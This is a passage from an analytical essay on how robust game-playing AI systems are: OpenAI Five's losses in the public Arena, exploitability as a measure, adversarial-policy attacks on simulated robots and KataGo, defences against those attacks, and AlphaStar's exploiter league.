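$$E(\pi) = \frac{1}{2} - \min_{\sigma} w(\pi, \sigma)$$

where $w(\pi, \sigma)$ is again the policy's chance of winning, averaged over the two sides. A perfect policy scores 0, and a policy that some opponent always beats scores 0.5.

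As an example, suppose that 999 in 1,000 opponents play in an ordinary way, one uses a rare strategy, and no other strategy does better against either of these two invented policies:

| | Wins against ordinary play | Wins against the rare strategy | Average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 99.5% | 10% | 99.4% | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 60% | 48% | 60.0% | 0.02 |

Policy A looks far stronger in a public test like the Arena. But anyone who knows the rare strategy can beat it nine times out of ten, while nobody can win much more than half their games against Policy B.

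The ten-win streak gives only a rough estimate of Five's exploitability. If we ignore how the team was selected, the lower bound on its true win rate is 74%, which would put Five's exploitability at 0.24 or more. The most cautious lower bound is 30%, and because that is below one half, Five's exploitability could still have been zero. The team probably did have better than even odds, since it won all ten games, but ten games are too few to tell how much better.

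Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, so they suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. By that standard, Five was only moderately secure, since the first human win took 459 games but one team had a repeatable strategy within four days.

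### Competing readings of the Arena

Before the Arena opened, the writer Gwern Branwen proposed a test. If the worldwide Dota community coordinated its attempts and still could not drag Five into a long game or "otherwise cheese it" (beat it with a trick), people could safely conclude that Five was very good. Irpan expected the community to succeed, and it did. He was also struck by N0tail's belief that OG would improve quickly over a series, because people take pride in learning from very few examples. The winning teams each had only a handful of games to learn from.

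OpenAI's Brockman was more positive, telling GamesBeat that the lack of easy exploits gave OpenAI more confidence that future systems could be "made robust and hard to subvert". His colleague Jonathan Raiman called the public reaction a strong validation of scaled-up reinforcement learning.

The ten-win strategy was not easy, but its difficulty only weakly supports Brockman's conclusion about deployed systems, because an attacker needs only one working strategy and can reuse it until the system changes. Brockman could reply that he meant what developers can fix once they know about a weakness. The Arena could not test that, because the model was frozen throughout.

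*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes the opposite view, calling Five "very brittle" because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. This is more accurate than the view that the Arena showed Five to be robust, but it overstates how widespread the reliable wins were, since most of the evidence comes from one team.

Other papers cite Five as an example of a strong system. In DeepMind's 2019 paper on its StarCraft II system AlphaStar, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write that Five defeated "99.4% of online players". This repeats the mistake of counting games as players and omits the fact that some teams beat Five repeatedly. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) credits training against a mix of current and past opponents with making Five robust to a wide range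 of opponents, but the passage does not weigh the Arena losses against this claim.

Some papers mention exploitation without citing the Arena figures. *Diversity is Strength* (2023), a paper on football-playing AI, says that Five and AlphaStar varied their responses too little, which made their weaknesses easy for people to exploit. In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in contests between people and AI, a critic, Cook, is reported as warning that Five might fail in situations it had never met in self-play, such as creep pulling. Cook added that skill in team fights could make Five look more competent overall than it was. The ten-win strategy fits both parts of this warning.

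### Attackers trained to find weaknesses

A month after the Arena, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which studied the same question in a controlled setting. They took simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play, froze their policies, and trained a new policy, called an adversarial policy, to beat each one. The adversarial policy could observe its victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

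In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% by staying on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over. To check the cause, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, but did worse than before against an ordinary blocker.

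Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. This is a reason to doubt that just any unusual play would have beaten Five in the Arena. The ten-win team needed a plan that targeted a particular weakness.

The robots were not superhuman, so their weaknesses might have resulted from limited skill. A comment in gwern's thread also gave some reason to think that Go programs were safer. The commenter, sorrge, wrote that finding flaws in AlphaGo had proved impossible, probably because of its tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one.

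*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, but it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's responses. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker.

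The second attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. The version with the hand-written rule lost 95.7% of 1,052 games when using 4,096 search steps per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best human players. Even with ten million steps per move, KataGo without the rule lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and human amateurs could beat the attacker.

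People could carry out this attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, and won even after giving it nine free stones, an enormous advantage.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. This suggests that gwern's test was too easy to pass. Even if nobody had beaten Five in the Arena, it could have had a serious weakness that a trained attacker would have found.

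### Defences

In all these studies, training against a known attack worked well against that attack and poorly against new ones. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner, the original adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it. A runner retrained only against the adversary also could no longer play well against ordinary blockers.

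KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the ring attack in December 2022. The original attacker soon lost all 50 test games against one version that used modest search. After more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on attack positions, ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

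| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these attackers used some form of the ring attack. A person would find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a different kind of network did not remove the weakness. A program that faces only opponents that play as it does may never learn to judge such positions properly.

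The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the nine-round experiment won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. This gives Brockman's view some support, since OpenAI could probably have trained Five to stop the ten-win strategy. But judging by the Go results, a modified version of the strategy might then have worked.

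### How far the comparison goes

None of the three adversarial-policy papers cites the Arena. Gleave and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 announcement of Five as an example of successful self-play, and Wang and colleagues cite the later technical paper as an example of superhuman performance. Tseng and colleagues do not cite any work on Five. Berner and colleagues may have made the connection easier to miss, because their account of the Arena gives the number of losses but not the ten-win streak.

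The attackers in the Arena were people, who had no access to Five's network and no copy to practise against when the Arena was closed. The winning teams played about six games each, while a program trained to attack can play millions. Their success after so few games suggests that Five's weakness was easier for people to find than KataGo's, which the human expert exploited by starting from an attack that a computer had discovered.

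The Go attacker lost to amateurs, so it clearly did not beat KataGo by being better at Go. The Arena doesn't rule out the equivalent explanation, that the winning teams were better at Dota 2, because the winners were mostly very strong players and nobody recorded how the ten-win team's strategy did against ordinary human teams. Nor did anyone have that team play a fixed number of games against Five and count every loss and abandoned draft. The Arena is therefore good evidence that people can find a weakness under realistic conditions, but poor evidence of its exact size.

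Later work has tested game-playing policies against both trained and human attackers. In *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games, a trained attacker eventually beat policies from every training method more than half the time. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reported similar tests in competitive Pokémon. Trained attackers won nearly all their games against the strongest agents, and strong human players adapted and began to win after enough games. N0tail had predicted the same pattern for OG, though the Pokémon agents were not superhuman.

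### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind built a search for weaknesses into AlphaStar's training. Besides the main agents, which it wanted to make as strong as possible, it trained two kinds of opponent. Main exploiters played against the main agents to find their flaws, while league exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole population of current and past agents. DeepMind regularly reset many exploiters to a policy that imitated human players, so that they would look for new weaknesses.

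When a main agent played past opponents, the system mostly chose those that it found hardest to beat. If $x$ is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the system picked that opponent with a probability proportional to

$$(1 - x)^p$$

where $p$ controls how strongly it favours difficult opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats 10% of the time comes up 8,100 times as often as one it beats 99% of the time. A rare but effective strategy therefore gets much more attention than it would in an ordinary average.

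Five also trained more often against past versions that could still beat it. But those versions had learned to beat earlier copies of Five, and OpenAI never trained an opponent specifically to defeat the current policy. If a main exploiter had discovered split-pushing, it would have been rewarded for repeating the tactic, and Five would have faced it often in training.

The strategy would still have been difficult to discover. Vinyals and colleagues argue that random exploration is very unlikely to produce the long series of actions that a new StarCraft strategy needs, which is why they relied on human games. Five did not start from human games, so adding exploiters might not have been enough.

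The league made AlphaStar stronger. In a simplified experiment, the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. During the full training run, the main agents got better against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies, while the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

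Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt the AlphaStar league for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses. The paper also cites published games in which very good players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive buildings placed near the opponent's base. An exploiter may therefore stop winning while the main agent still has flaws.

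AlphaStar never faced a public test like the Arena. It played online under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this did not directly measure how well it would hold up against repeated play by the same opponents. Huang and colleagues tested repeated play with their own system, which was trained with exploiter agents that had specific strategies to pursue. It won 35 of 65 games against four professionals, which is a good result, but the professionals still won almost half the games.

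*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which compares ways of training agents for a card game, suggests that outside opponents can also help. Two of the methods differed only in a setting that made one group of agents keep playing against fixed opponents. That group did best against all four outside opponents, including two large language models, but came near the bottom in a tournament among the trained agents. Judging Five by its results against other versions of itself could therefore have favoured the wrong kind of training.

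### Rerun

After the Arena, OpenAI trained a stronger agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of Five's training environment. Rerun used about 20% as much computation as Five. Berner and colleagues date the training from 18 May to 12 June 2019, but also say it took two months. OpenAI stopped training once Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final version of Five.

OpenAI trained Rerun to show how much computation it had saved by updating Five instead of restarting training after every change. In the main text of their paper, Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and people, and no tests of Rerun against split-pushing or any other strategy from the Arena. Like Five, Rerun learned through self-play, so it had no obvious new source of such strategies.

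The version of Five that beat OG had won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, according to an OpenAI statement that gwern quotes, but Five still lost ten games in a row to one team in the Arena. A policy's win rate against Five is therefore weak evidence of how it would have done against that team.
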